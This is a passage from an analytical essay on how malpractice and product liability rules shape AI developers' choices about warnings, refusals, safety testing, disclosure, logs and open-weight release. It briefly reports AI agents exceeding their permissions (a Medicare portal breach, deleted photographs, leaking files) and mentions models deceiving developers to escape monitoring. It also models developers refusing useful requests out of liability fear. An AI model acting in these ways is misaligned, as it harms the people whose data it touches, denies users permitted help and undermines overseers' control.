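Caps leave most of malpractice law in place. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used the US military health system to study what happens when the threat of a lawsuit disappears. Active-duty service members could not sue over treatment at a military hospital. Their family members could sue over treatment there, and the service members themselves could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Hospital closures on some bases made the comparison more convincing because they moved patients to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

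Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that spending on hospital stays was 5 percent lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to the patients. According to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, much of the difference seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, and the effect on total American health spending is limited. A 5 percent reduction is modest, given that these patients could not sue at all.

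Childbirth was again an exception. In a 2020 study of the same military system, Frakes and Gruber found more caesareans where patients could not sue, as Currie and MacLeod's work would suggest. They found no measurable effect on birth outcomes.

If liability made doctors much more careful, patients should do better where the threat of lawsuits is greater. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between the risk of liability and the quality of care. Of the twelve studies that used measures such as patient safety and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found one in some of their analyses.

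An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that the review may have missed some effects by combining subtle legal reforms with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums. It added that doctors often don't fully understand the law and don't respond to real differences in their legal risk. Liability may therefore improve care in some cases, but a large and general improvement would have been hard to miss. The evidence also concerns negligence as American courts apply it to doctors, and a different rule could have different effects.

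### Which defensive habits would survive strict liability?

A precaution can save a defendant money in two ways. It can prevent injuries, and it can make a court less likely to find fault when an injury happens anyway. Let p₀ be the chance of an injury without the precaution and p₁ the chance with it. Let q₀ and q₁ be the chances that the defendant must pay for an injury without and with the precaution, and let D be the damages. The expected saving is:

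D × (p₀q₀ − p₁q₁) = D × q₀(p₀ − p₁) + D × p₁(q₀ − q₁)

After the second equals sign, the term containing p₀ − p₁ is the saving from preventing injuries, and the term containing q₀ − q₁ is the saving from legal protection. If the law makes a developer pay for any harm it causes, q₀ and q₁ are both 1, so legal protection saves nothing and the precaution saves only D × (p₀ − p₁).

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about medicines, and 10 of them lead to injuries that cost $100,000 each. A standard warning would reduce the expected number of injuries only to 9.9. Under negligence, the developer must pay for 30 percent of injuries if it gives no warning and 10 percent if it does.

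| Rule | Expected damages without the warning | Expected damages with the warning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $300,000 | $99,000 | $201,000 |
| Liability for any harm caused | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $10,000 |

If the warning annoys users enough to cost the developer $50,000, the developer will add it under negligence but not under strict liability. Leaving it out is better for society, because the warning prevents only $10,000 of harm.

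The strict rule can lead the developer to refuse questions it would answer under negligence. Suppose the answers earn it $600,000. Under negligence, it answers and adds the warning. Under the strict rule, it expects to pay about $1 million, so it refuses, however much the answers are worth to users.

Under strict liability, developers would therefore drop warnings and other precautions that are useful only as evidence of care. They would still refuse requests and withhold uses when doing so prevents them from causing an injury, and would often do so more. If doctors faced the same rule, they would have less reason to order a useless scan and more reason to turn away a risky patient.

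Only the strictest rule would remove this kind of warning. Under both American and European product liability law, courts consider warnings or instructions when deciding whether a product is defective, so a warning can still give a developer legal protection.

Differences between doctors and developers limit what the medical studies can show about AI. Doctors carry malpractice insurance, and Kessler notes that their premiums depend little on their own records, so they bear little of the financial cost of an injury, though they still face the stress, lost time and reputational damage of a lawsuit. Military doctors have even more financial protection, because family members who sue over their treatment sue the government. An AI developer that pays damages from its own funds should respond more than doctors do to the size of those damages, and its lawyers will know the law better than most doctors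 do.

Court errors also weaken the link between careful treatment and malpractice payments. Kessler cites research finding that only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the cases that led to compensation showed no evidence of negligence. Strict liability would avoid mistakes about fault, but courts could still misjudge what caused an injury.

Doctors and AI developers are also paid differently. A health insurer usually covers an extra scan, and the doctor often earns a fee for it. Kessler thinks defensive medicine would probably not be an important social problem if patients and doctors bore the cost of extra care. He and McClellan found that limits on liability had a smaller effect on patients with milder heart disease in areas where many people belonged to managed care plans, which hold down unnecessary treatment. A developer that charges a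 flat monthly fee has no such financial reason to do more, so fear of lawsuits may lead it to do less while leading doctors to do more.

The third difference is that users can seldom sue a developer for refusing a request, while patients can sue a doctor for doing too little. The best medical comparison for AI refusals is therefore avoidance, which economists have studied mostly through where doctors choose to practise. The 5 percent fall in military hospital spending comes mainly from doctors providing less unnecessary care, so it is a poor guide to how many useful answers a strictly liable developer would withhold.

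### How jurors judge doctors who override AI

Medical AI gives a court something new to compare a doctor's decision with. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people use that comparison. In 2023 and 2024 they asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a fictional malpractice case. A cancer patient suffered harm after her doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system and chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The Americans gave these average ratings:

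| Dose the doctor chose | AI recommended that dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Americans rated a doctor's decision about 0.4 points higher when it matched the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor chose, and about 0.3 points higher when the doctor chose the standard dose. They gave the lowest rating to a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care, which went against both the AI and standard care. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, they judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable.

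The German doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, not juries. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor who accepted the AI's standard advice (6.03) above one who rejected it (5.31). Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the experiment covers only one case, and every version ended in harm, so it can't show whether following the AI makes harm more or less likely, which also affects how often patients sue.

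Radiologists may have more reason to worry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

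When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third. Hospitals and doctors who face negligence claims therefore have a reason to want developers to measure and disclose error rates, even if developers would rather not publish them.

Some doctors already worry that AI will affect their legal liability. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, one of whom worried that a record of accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation could affect their liability. A British general practitioner quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared that a patient would sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested." *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September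 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

Bernstein and colleagues used the brain-bleed case again in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an experiment with 282 participants that varied whether the radiologist had examined the scan once or twice. Nearly 75 percent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the scan was read once, compared with 53 percent when it was read twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that reading scans twice would take longer but reduce liability when a radiologist misses something.

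In the experiment, the radiologist missed the bleeding either way, so the second reading prevented no harm. Its only benefit was legal protection, which a precaution no longer provides when a defendant must pay for any harm it causes. Under such a rule, a hospital would pay for the missed bleed whether the scan was read once or twice, and would have reason to order second readings only if they caught enough missed bleeds to justify the radiologists' time.

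## Testing for risks and disclosing them

A hospital can decide whether second readings are worth the radiologists' time only if someone has measured how many bleeds they catch. Likewise, AI developers can't decide whether most of their precautions are worthwhile without measuring how well they work, and often nobody else has the access or expertise to do it. Society relies on developers to discover what their models might do, so Ramakrishnan finds it disturbing that liability can discourage them from testing, since a plaintiff may later use the results against them.

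A developer makes three decisions about a risk. It decides whether to look for problems, by testing a model before release or investigating an accident afterwards. If it finds a problem, it decides whether to retrain the model, restrict it or accept the risk. It also decides whether to publish what it found. A developer that fixes a flaw without disclosing it protects its own users but doesn't warn other companies with the same flaw. Even a completely open developer can have nothing useful to report if it never ran the test.

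### What a test is worth to a company that always pays

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares how liability rules affect a company's incentive to learn about the dangers it creates. The reasoning is simplest when the company can pay any damages and its victims always recover their full losses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its agent has a hidden tendency to leak outsiders' files. This tendency would cause $50 million of harm. Retraining would remove it but cost $15 million.

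If the developer doesn't test, the expected harm is $10 million. Retraining would cost $15 million, so the developer releases the agent as it is. If it tests, it retrains only if it finds the tendency, so the expected cost of retraining is $3 million. The test therefore saves society $7 million, before subtracting the cost of the test itself. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm, so it saves the same amount and will run the test whenever the test is worthwhile for society.

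Under negligence, whether testing is worthwhile for a developer depends on how courts judge reasonable care. If they ask whether the developer acted reasonably given what it knew, a developer that didn't test owes nothing, because it had no reason to spend $15 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm. Testing would only make it worse off, since it would have to retrain the agent if it found the tendency. But if courts ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested, a developer that skipped the test must pay for the harm, and testing becomes worthwhile again.

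Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise Shavell's conclusion in the same way: strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. They also cite work by Shavell and Louis Kaplow in which negligence makes companies spend too much on information. A company that learns exactly what courts require can meet the standard and stop paying for the remaining harm, which saves it money without reducing the harm.

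Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can weaken the incentive to test under either rule. A company that has not tested can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it tests, it may discover that its risk is higher and that it needs more expensive cover. A cautious company may prefer not to take that chance, even though testing would help it prevent harm.

### When victims cannot trace the harm

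Many victims of AI will struggle to prove what harmed them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would show the developer how to reduce that chance to 6 percent. The test is clearly worth running, since it prevents $4 million of expected harm. But it also produces records showing that the model can cause this kind of harm, and these raise a victim's chance of proving causation from 40 to 70 percent. Under strict liability, the developer's expected costs are:

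Without the test: 10% × $100 million × 40% = $4.0 million

With the test: $1 million + 6% × $100 million × 70% = $5.2 million

The developer does not run the test, even though it would make the product safer, because its expected damages would rise from $4.0 million to $4.2 million and it would also have to pay for the test. If victims could always prove causation, the developer would test, because its expected damages would be $10 million without the test and $7 million with it. It would also test if the records raised victims' chance of proving causation from 40 percent to less than 50 percent.

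Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American law creates this problem for chemicals. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure needs research linking the product to the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. If it does none, the victim usually has no case, but if it finds a danger, it gives plaintiffs their most important evidence. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of chemicals in commerce, and she partly blames the law.

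Some of this ignorance is unavoidable. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents, half of them controls. Wagner distinguishes such questions from those that a reasonable investment in research could answer. She argues that courts make victims bear the burden of both kinds of uncertainty. Courts also fail to protect manufacturers that do exemplary research, which can still face crushing liability.

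The legal scholar Margaret Berger reached a similar conclusion in 1997. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, she explains why a company may rationally decide that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose." Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024) adds that many companies have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research on their products.

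The 80 percent figure does not measure the effect of liability, because Wagner also blames markets and weak regulation. A company with no fear of lawsuits might still have seen little profit in studying an old chemical. Wagner acknowledges that her argument is weaker for injuries that appear immediately or have a distinctive cause, because victims can trace these without the manufacturer's research.

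AI causes some harms that victims can prove from records and others that are hard to detect without research. The woman whose photographs an agent deleted can show what happened if somebody kept a record of the agent's actions. The family of a chatbot user may have the conversations on a phone. But if a chatbot makes lonely people slightly lonelier over several years, the harm, like cancer from a chemical, has many possible causes and shows up mainly in statistics, and the developer holds much of the data. Liability is most likely to discourage research into such slow psychological effects and into criminal misuse that victims cannot trace to a particular model.

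### The same test under negligence

Negligence can either encourage or discourage testing in the $100 million example. If courts treat running the test and making the fix as reasonable care, a developer that does both pays only for the test, while one that does neither pays damages whenever a victim proves causation. But testing can hurt a developer if juries see its records of the remaining 6 percent risk as proof that it knowingly released a dangerous model, and see a developer that never tested as innocent.

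| Rule and evidence | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability; records make causation easier to prove | $4.0 million | $5.2 million | Stays ignorant |
| Strict liability; victims always prove causation | $10.0 million | $7.0 million | Tests |
| Negligence; testing counts as reasonable care | $4.0 million | $1.0 million | Tests |
| Negligence; only the test records prove fault | 0 | $5.2 million | Stays ignorant |

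Real courts will fall somewhere between the two versions of negligence. For example, if courts would find fault in 75 percent of cases where the developer didn't test, the developer will test as long as they would find fault in fewer than about 48 percent of cases where it did.

A victim who sues for negligence must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the model did. In the example, the test would have prevented only four accidents in ten, so a victim of the untested model can't show that the test would probably have prevented hers. Under the ordinary standard of proof, she loses even if everyone agrees that the developer should have tested. Weil uses this kind of problem to argue for strict liability.

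Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would be unfair to victims. For instance, when a manufacturer fails to give a warning, many courts presume the user would have followed it. But the third row of the table holds only if courts extend this approach to missing safety tests.

Ramakrishnan concludes that evidence of fault is less dangerous to a developer under strict liability than under negligence, because a victim can win without it. But evidence of causation is more dangerous, as with high capability scores. In the example, easier proof of causation adds $1.8 million to the expected damages of a strictly liable developer that tests. Under negligence, it would add $900,000 if courts found such a developer at fault half the time. A strictly liable developer also can't offset this cost by citing the test as evidence of care.

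Evidence of fault still matters somewhat under strict liability, because a jury can add punitive damages if it thinks the developer knew of a danger and ignored it. Even when victims always prove causation, the test saves the developer only $3 million. That saving would disappear if the test's records led juries to add an average of $50 million in punitive damages to each award.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about records. In *Catastrophic Liability*, they argue that a developer that documents its tests and safety decisions can prove it was careful, and so reduce its liability. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners negligent for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Kierans and colleagues infer from this that courts could expect AI developers to follow voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology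 (NIST), even if their competitors don't. That guidance includes having a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk.

Developers do cite their testing as evidence of reasonable care. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week before releasing the model their son used. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that it publishes a scorecard of the results. If the court accepts this evidence, other developers will have more reason to test.

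This argument assumes a negligence rule, because under the strictest rule proof of care can help a developer avoid only punitive damages. Even under negligence, documents can be used against the developer that wrote them. Kierans and colleagues themselves say that a company faces legal danger if it acknowledges a catastrophic risk, promises to follow a standard and then ignores that standard. This danger gives companies a good reason to keep such promises, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to advise against making them.

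### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring companies to disclose what they know about their products' risks can lead them to learn less about those risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, they publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested, so their suspicion doesn't force companies to disclose bad results.

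Suppose a test is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Publishing good news would raise the company's profit by $6 million, and publishing bad news would lower it by $4 million. If the company can hide bad news, the test is worth about $3 million to it, assuming buyers don't take silence as a bad sign. If it must publish the result either way, the test is worth $1 million. If the test costs $2 million, the company will therefore run it only if it can hide a bad result.

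Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what companies already know, but voluntary disclosure gives them more reason to learn more. The same is true under negligence, because companies that take enough care pay no damages and buyers still bear the remaining risk.

Under strict liability, the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference in the model. Buyers know that the company will compensate them, so the risk doesn't affect what they will pay, and the company loses no sales by publishing bad news. The company still has a reason to learn about the risk, because its price has to cover the damages it expects to pay. On these assumptions, strict liability makes companies more willing to disclose risks.

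AI departs from the model in ways that bring the conflict back. Compensation is often incomplete, and a bad test result may help victims win cases they would otherwise lose. Disclosure is also useful for more than deciding what to buy. A deployer that knows an agent tends to exceed its permissions can restrict the agent's access to files, and other developers can check their own models for the same fault. These warnings are still needed when the developer is strictly liable, but the developer gains little or nothing from preventing accidents caused by other companies' models.

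### What lawsuits bring into the open

Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew. During the 1990s, some doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability for medical injuries, even though it would have made patients' cases easier to win. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, explain this by noting that insurance usually pays doctors' damages but can't restore their reputations. In a negligence case, lawyers question the doctor about every decision, and a verdict for the patient tells the public that the doctor fell below professional standards. A strict liability case may establish only that the treatment caused the injury.

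Jacob and Shapira therefore think that negligence produces more useful public information, which helps patients avoid bad doctors and customers avoid careless companies. They also apply the argument to new technology, suggesting that negligence may suit self-driving cars better than strict liability. A negligence case against an AI developer could reveal whether its staff had warned of a danger and whether managers had cut a test short, while a strict liability case might never reach those questions.

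Ramakrishnan accepts that this advantage is real but doubts it is large. Plaintiffs suing AI developers already have a reason to look for evidence of bad conduct, because it can bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Several complaints against OpenAI besides the Raines' make detailed allegations about rushed testing. He also objects to making an injured person with a strong case go through a longer and more expensive lawsuit so that the public can learn from it.

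The public often learns less from negligence lawsuits than Jacob and Shapira's argument implies. Companies can settle before trial, as Character.AI and Google did in *Garcia*, and a settlement may keep documents secret. Jacob and Shapira criticise secret settlements for this reason. The greater problem is that employees may write fewer messages if they expect lawyers to read them. Negligence lawsuits can therefore expose existing records but discourage companies from creating new ones, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI developers.

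### How hospitals and hacked companies respond

Cybersecurity provides the clearest evidence that fear of lawsuits can limit what organisations learn. After a company reports a break-in, its insurer often puts a lawyer in charge, and the lawyer brings in technical investigators, which makes it easier to argue that the findings are confidential legal advice. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the information. As a result, even insurers often don't know which precautions work.

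Schwarcz and Wolff had studied the practice in more detail with Daniel Woods in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on more than 60 interviews with people in the field. Lawyers frequently told investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defences, and they restricted who inside the company could see the conclusions. The interviews do not show how many later break-ins fuller investigations would have prevented.

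In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see no reason to think AI will be different. They describe companies burying findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Strict liability might reduce that incentive, because such evidence would matter less. But an investigation of an AI accident also has to establish whether the model, the deployer's software or the user caused it, and a strictly liable developer would have more reason to fear the answer.

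Some hospitals have disclosed errors without raising their costs. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when its own review found the care unreasonable, while continuing to defend care it considered reasonable. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 for every 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the health system spent less on compensation and legal costs.

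The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the programme may not have caused all of the decline. The programme combined disclosure with quick offers of money, and the hospital system paid its own claims, so it kept the savings. Its patients usually already knew that something had gone wrong. A developer that tells people about an injury they would never have traced to its model is more likely to create new claims than to settle old ones cheaply.

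Evidence on apology laws supports this concern. Most American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, in the hope that patients who receive one will be less likely to sue. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested this with claims data from a large national malpractice insurer. For doctors who don't regularly perform surgery, the laws made lawsuits more likely and increased the average payment. They had no substantial effect on surgeons.

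The explanation may be that an apology tells some patients for the first time that the doctor made a mistake, while a surgeon's patient is more likely to know already. Even if the apology can't be used in court, the patient still knows about the mistake, and a lawyer can look for other evidence of it. A law that kept AI test results out of court would have the same weakness if the developer also had to publish them.

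AI developers have recently disclosed more than these incentives would suggest. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. The company did this while facing many lawsuits, so liability doesn't prevent all openness. Developers also want to keep the trust of customers, regulators and their own staff.

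OpenAI took much longer to tell the affected government about another incident. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable." Fear of legal consequences could explain the delay, but so could slow detection or confusion about whom to tell. The list of 19 cases doesn't show whether legal fears affected disclosure either, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI left out or how soon it would have published without the threat of lawsuits.

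### Laws that require or reward disclosure

California and New York have passed laws that require disclosure directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

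New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small compared with the damages a serious accident could bring, so a developer that cared only about money might sometimes prefer the fine to complying. The Senate draft that would override state AI laws could remove both states' requirements.

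Schwarcz and Wolff think California is right to emphasise reporting over liability, because regulators and insurers can't judge which precautions work without data on incidents. But the state's SB 53 would cover few incidents like the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An incident in which an agent gets into a government database, with minor direct effects, probably doesn't qualify.

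SB 53 also gives developers considerable freedom to choose which tests to run. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests this is a weakness, because a developer that has to publish bad results may choose tests less likely to produce them. California reduces the problem by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, but any plaintiff can read the risk assessments that developers publish.

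The RISE Act would offer AI developers legal protection in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025. It would shield developers from civil lawsuits over errors that an AI product makes when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical descriptions of the model and its instructions, tell professionals about its known limitations, and update this information within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure. Developers who acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would get no protection.

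A developer covered by this bill would risk little by publishing a weakness, and professionals could use the warning to check the model's work. But the duty to update begins only when the developer discovers a failure. A developer that stopped looking for failures would have nothing new to disclose and could keep its protection unless a court considered its ignorance reckless. Fixing an error it had disclosed would also save it nothing in damages. Trout and colleagues want legislatures to make liability clearer but warn against replacing it with blanket immunity for companies that obtain a certificate.

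Confidential reporting gives developers less protection. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on the American system for reporting aviation safety problems. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. The aviation system mainly collects reports of near misses, which rarely give anyone a reason to sue. An AI database could begin with cases in which a developer stopped an agent before it did damage.

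Accidents are harder to handle, because a victim may need the information in the report. Trout and colleagues also want governments to adjust the rules on what plaintiffs can demand from companies, so that companies no longer profit from burying or destroying data. In the $100 million example, suppose the law kept the test records completely confidential, leaving the victim's chance of proof at 40 percent. The strictly liable developer would then pay $3.4 million with the test and $4.0 million without it, so it would test. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $6 million, and the part that victims bore themselves would fall from $6.0 million to $3.6 million.

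If a developer would have tested anyway, this protection would deprive its victims of evidence without making them safer. A legislature could limit the damage by protecting only the analysis and leaving the underlying facts available. American law already makes this distinction for hospitals, which can keep certain reports to patient safety organisations confidential but can't use this protection to hide the patient's original medical record.

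Pooling information after lawsuits end avoids much of the conflict, because the company has already paid. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which collected old malpractice cases. Its findings became recommended practice and helped reduce deaths sharply. AI insurers could do the same with settled claims, though the model involved may be out of date by then.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages to the victim or the government if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example, the strictly liable developer would test if these extra damages were more than $30 million, because its expected cost without the test would then exceed $5.2 million.

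The extra damages needed rise quickly when harm is difficult to trace. If victims of an untested model could prove causation only 10 percent of the time, the extra damages would have to exceed $420 million to have the same effect. A court can't impose them on a developer whose role nobody discovers, so this remedy is weakest where developers gain the most from not knowing their models' risks. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully solve the problem.

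Courts could instead reduce what victims have to prove when a developer failed to test, so that the developer could no longer rely on a lack of evidence to protect it. In the example, testing becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of proving causation against a developer that didn't test rises above 52 percent. Wagner wants to make manufacturers responsible for basic safety research. European courts will be able to presume a defect or a causal link in some cases too complex for the victim to prove.

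Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects gives developers a reason not to study dangers or publish what they find. A single developer gains nothing from its own failure to test, but the defence may protect all developers if none of them studies a particular danger. The first to publish a discovery would make the defence harder to use for its own later products and its competitors'.

Governments could require specific tests instead of relying on developers' incentives. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if regulators could choose the required tests perfectly, but existing rules have gaps. American manufacturers have to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, for example, but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. A fixed list of AI tests would become outdated much faster.

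Ramakrishnan would therefore give government officials or independent experts legal power to check that developers are investigating their risks properly. Independent evaluators already test some models for dangerous capabilities, but only with the developers' permission. Many evaluators also used to work for the companies, and some may still have financial ties to them. A legal right of access would let evaluators report bad results without risking their ability to test the next model. Governments would still need to find enough experts without such ties.

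## Keeping or avoiding logs

In a lawsuit over a single accident, a log often matters more than safety tests because it shows what the model did on that occasion rather than what it might do. The log of the agent that deleted the family photographs would contain the designer's instruction, the folder permissions the agent read, the version of the model and every command it ran. If one of those commands deleted the woman's folder, she has proved what destroyed her photographs. If none did, the hosting company's own software becomes a more likely cause, and the developer has a strong defence.

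Both sides have relied on chat records in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. His parents based their complaint on conversations they found on his phone. OpenAI answered that his full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times.

Who holds a log depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every request. A deployer that builds an app on the model may keep its own log, and users may have copies of their conversations. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to record anything, and someone using it to commit a crime has good reason not to.

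### Untraceable harm and open weights

Ramakrishnan argues that developers can benefit from choosing the riskier kind of release because victims must prove causation. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a company's network. If the developer hosts the model, it may have a log of the criminal's requests. If the developer released the model openly and the criminal downloaded it, the developer has no record, and the victim will struggle to show which model the criminal used. Open release also makes misuse more likely, because the developer can't block a request or close an account. The developer therefore contributes to more harm but pays for a smaller share of it.

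Under negligence, a court can hold the choice of release against the developer. Under strict liability, Ramakrishnan sees nothing to offset the reward, because the developer owes the same damages for proven harm whether or not it had a good reason to publish the weights. Some invented figures show how this works:

| | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from misuse | $20 million | $30 million |
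| Chance that victims prove causation | 60% | 20% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $12 million | $6 million |
| Expected damages under negligence, if courts find fault in 10% of hosted cases and 50% of open ones | $1.2 million | $3 million |

A strictly liable developer saves $6 million by openly releasing the model's weights instead of hosting the model, although open release adds $10 million of harm. Under negligence, the developer saves $1.8 million by hosting. But hosting is cheaper under negligence only if courts find open release careless more than twice as often as hosting. If they find fault equally often with both, open release is still cheaper, and if they always consider both reasonable, the developer owes nothing either way. Open release may still be better for society if it brings outsiders more than $10 million in extra benefits.

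Proving carelessness can also make it easier to prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury may conclude that a careless act caused an accident if the act made that kind of accident more likely. Ramakrishnan thinks judges might be less lenient about causation under strict liability, though he calls this speculative. In the example, if leniency raised the chance of proving causation against a careless open developer from 20 to 40 percent, the developer's expected damages under negligence would double to $6 million.

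The argument is weaker when victims can identify the model in another way. Police may find it on a seized computer, and a business that builds an open model into its product knows which model it used. In the example, strict liability stops favouring open weights once victims of open models can prove causation in more than 40 percent of cases. The problem therefore arises mainly when criminals use open models anonymously.

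Hosted logs help only if somebody connects them to the attack. A victim who sees only malware doesn't know which developer to ask. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a group it linked to the Chinese state using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that it had notified those affected. Victims in such cases depend on the developer to search its own logs for evidence that could support a claim against it. Even if the developer finds that evidence, it can argue that the attackers would have succeeded with a different model.

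Logs are more valuable to a developer that expects many false accusations. Suppose people blame a model for 100 accidents of equal size, and it caused 30 of them. With complete logs, the developer pays for 30. If courts would make it pay for 40 without logs, keeping them saves it money even under strict liability. A developer that publishes open weights gives up both this protection and the evidence that could be used against it.

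Courts can also change what victims have to prove. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. A similar rule could divide damages among developers of several open models, any of which a criminal might have used. But the DES makers sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in ability, and free downloads are a poor measure of market share.

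American juries can add punitive damages for a reckless release, even in a strict liability case. Strict liability therefore lacks a counterweight to the incentive to avoid logs only for ordinary compensation. But victims must still prove causation to receive punitive damages, which is difficult without logs.

### When missing evidence counts against the developer

Europe's Product Liability Directive deals with missing evidence in Articles 9 and 10. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The woman could show what her folder contained before and after the agent ran and then ask for the agent's log. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate and consider trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable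 form, which is useful when a log runs to millions of lines. A developer can ask for evidence from the claimant in the same way.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but tells courts to presume some points, unless the developer proves otherwise:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
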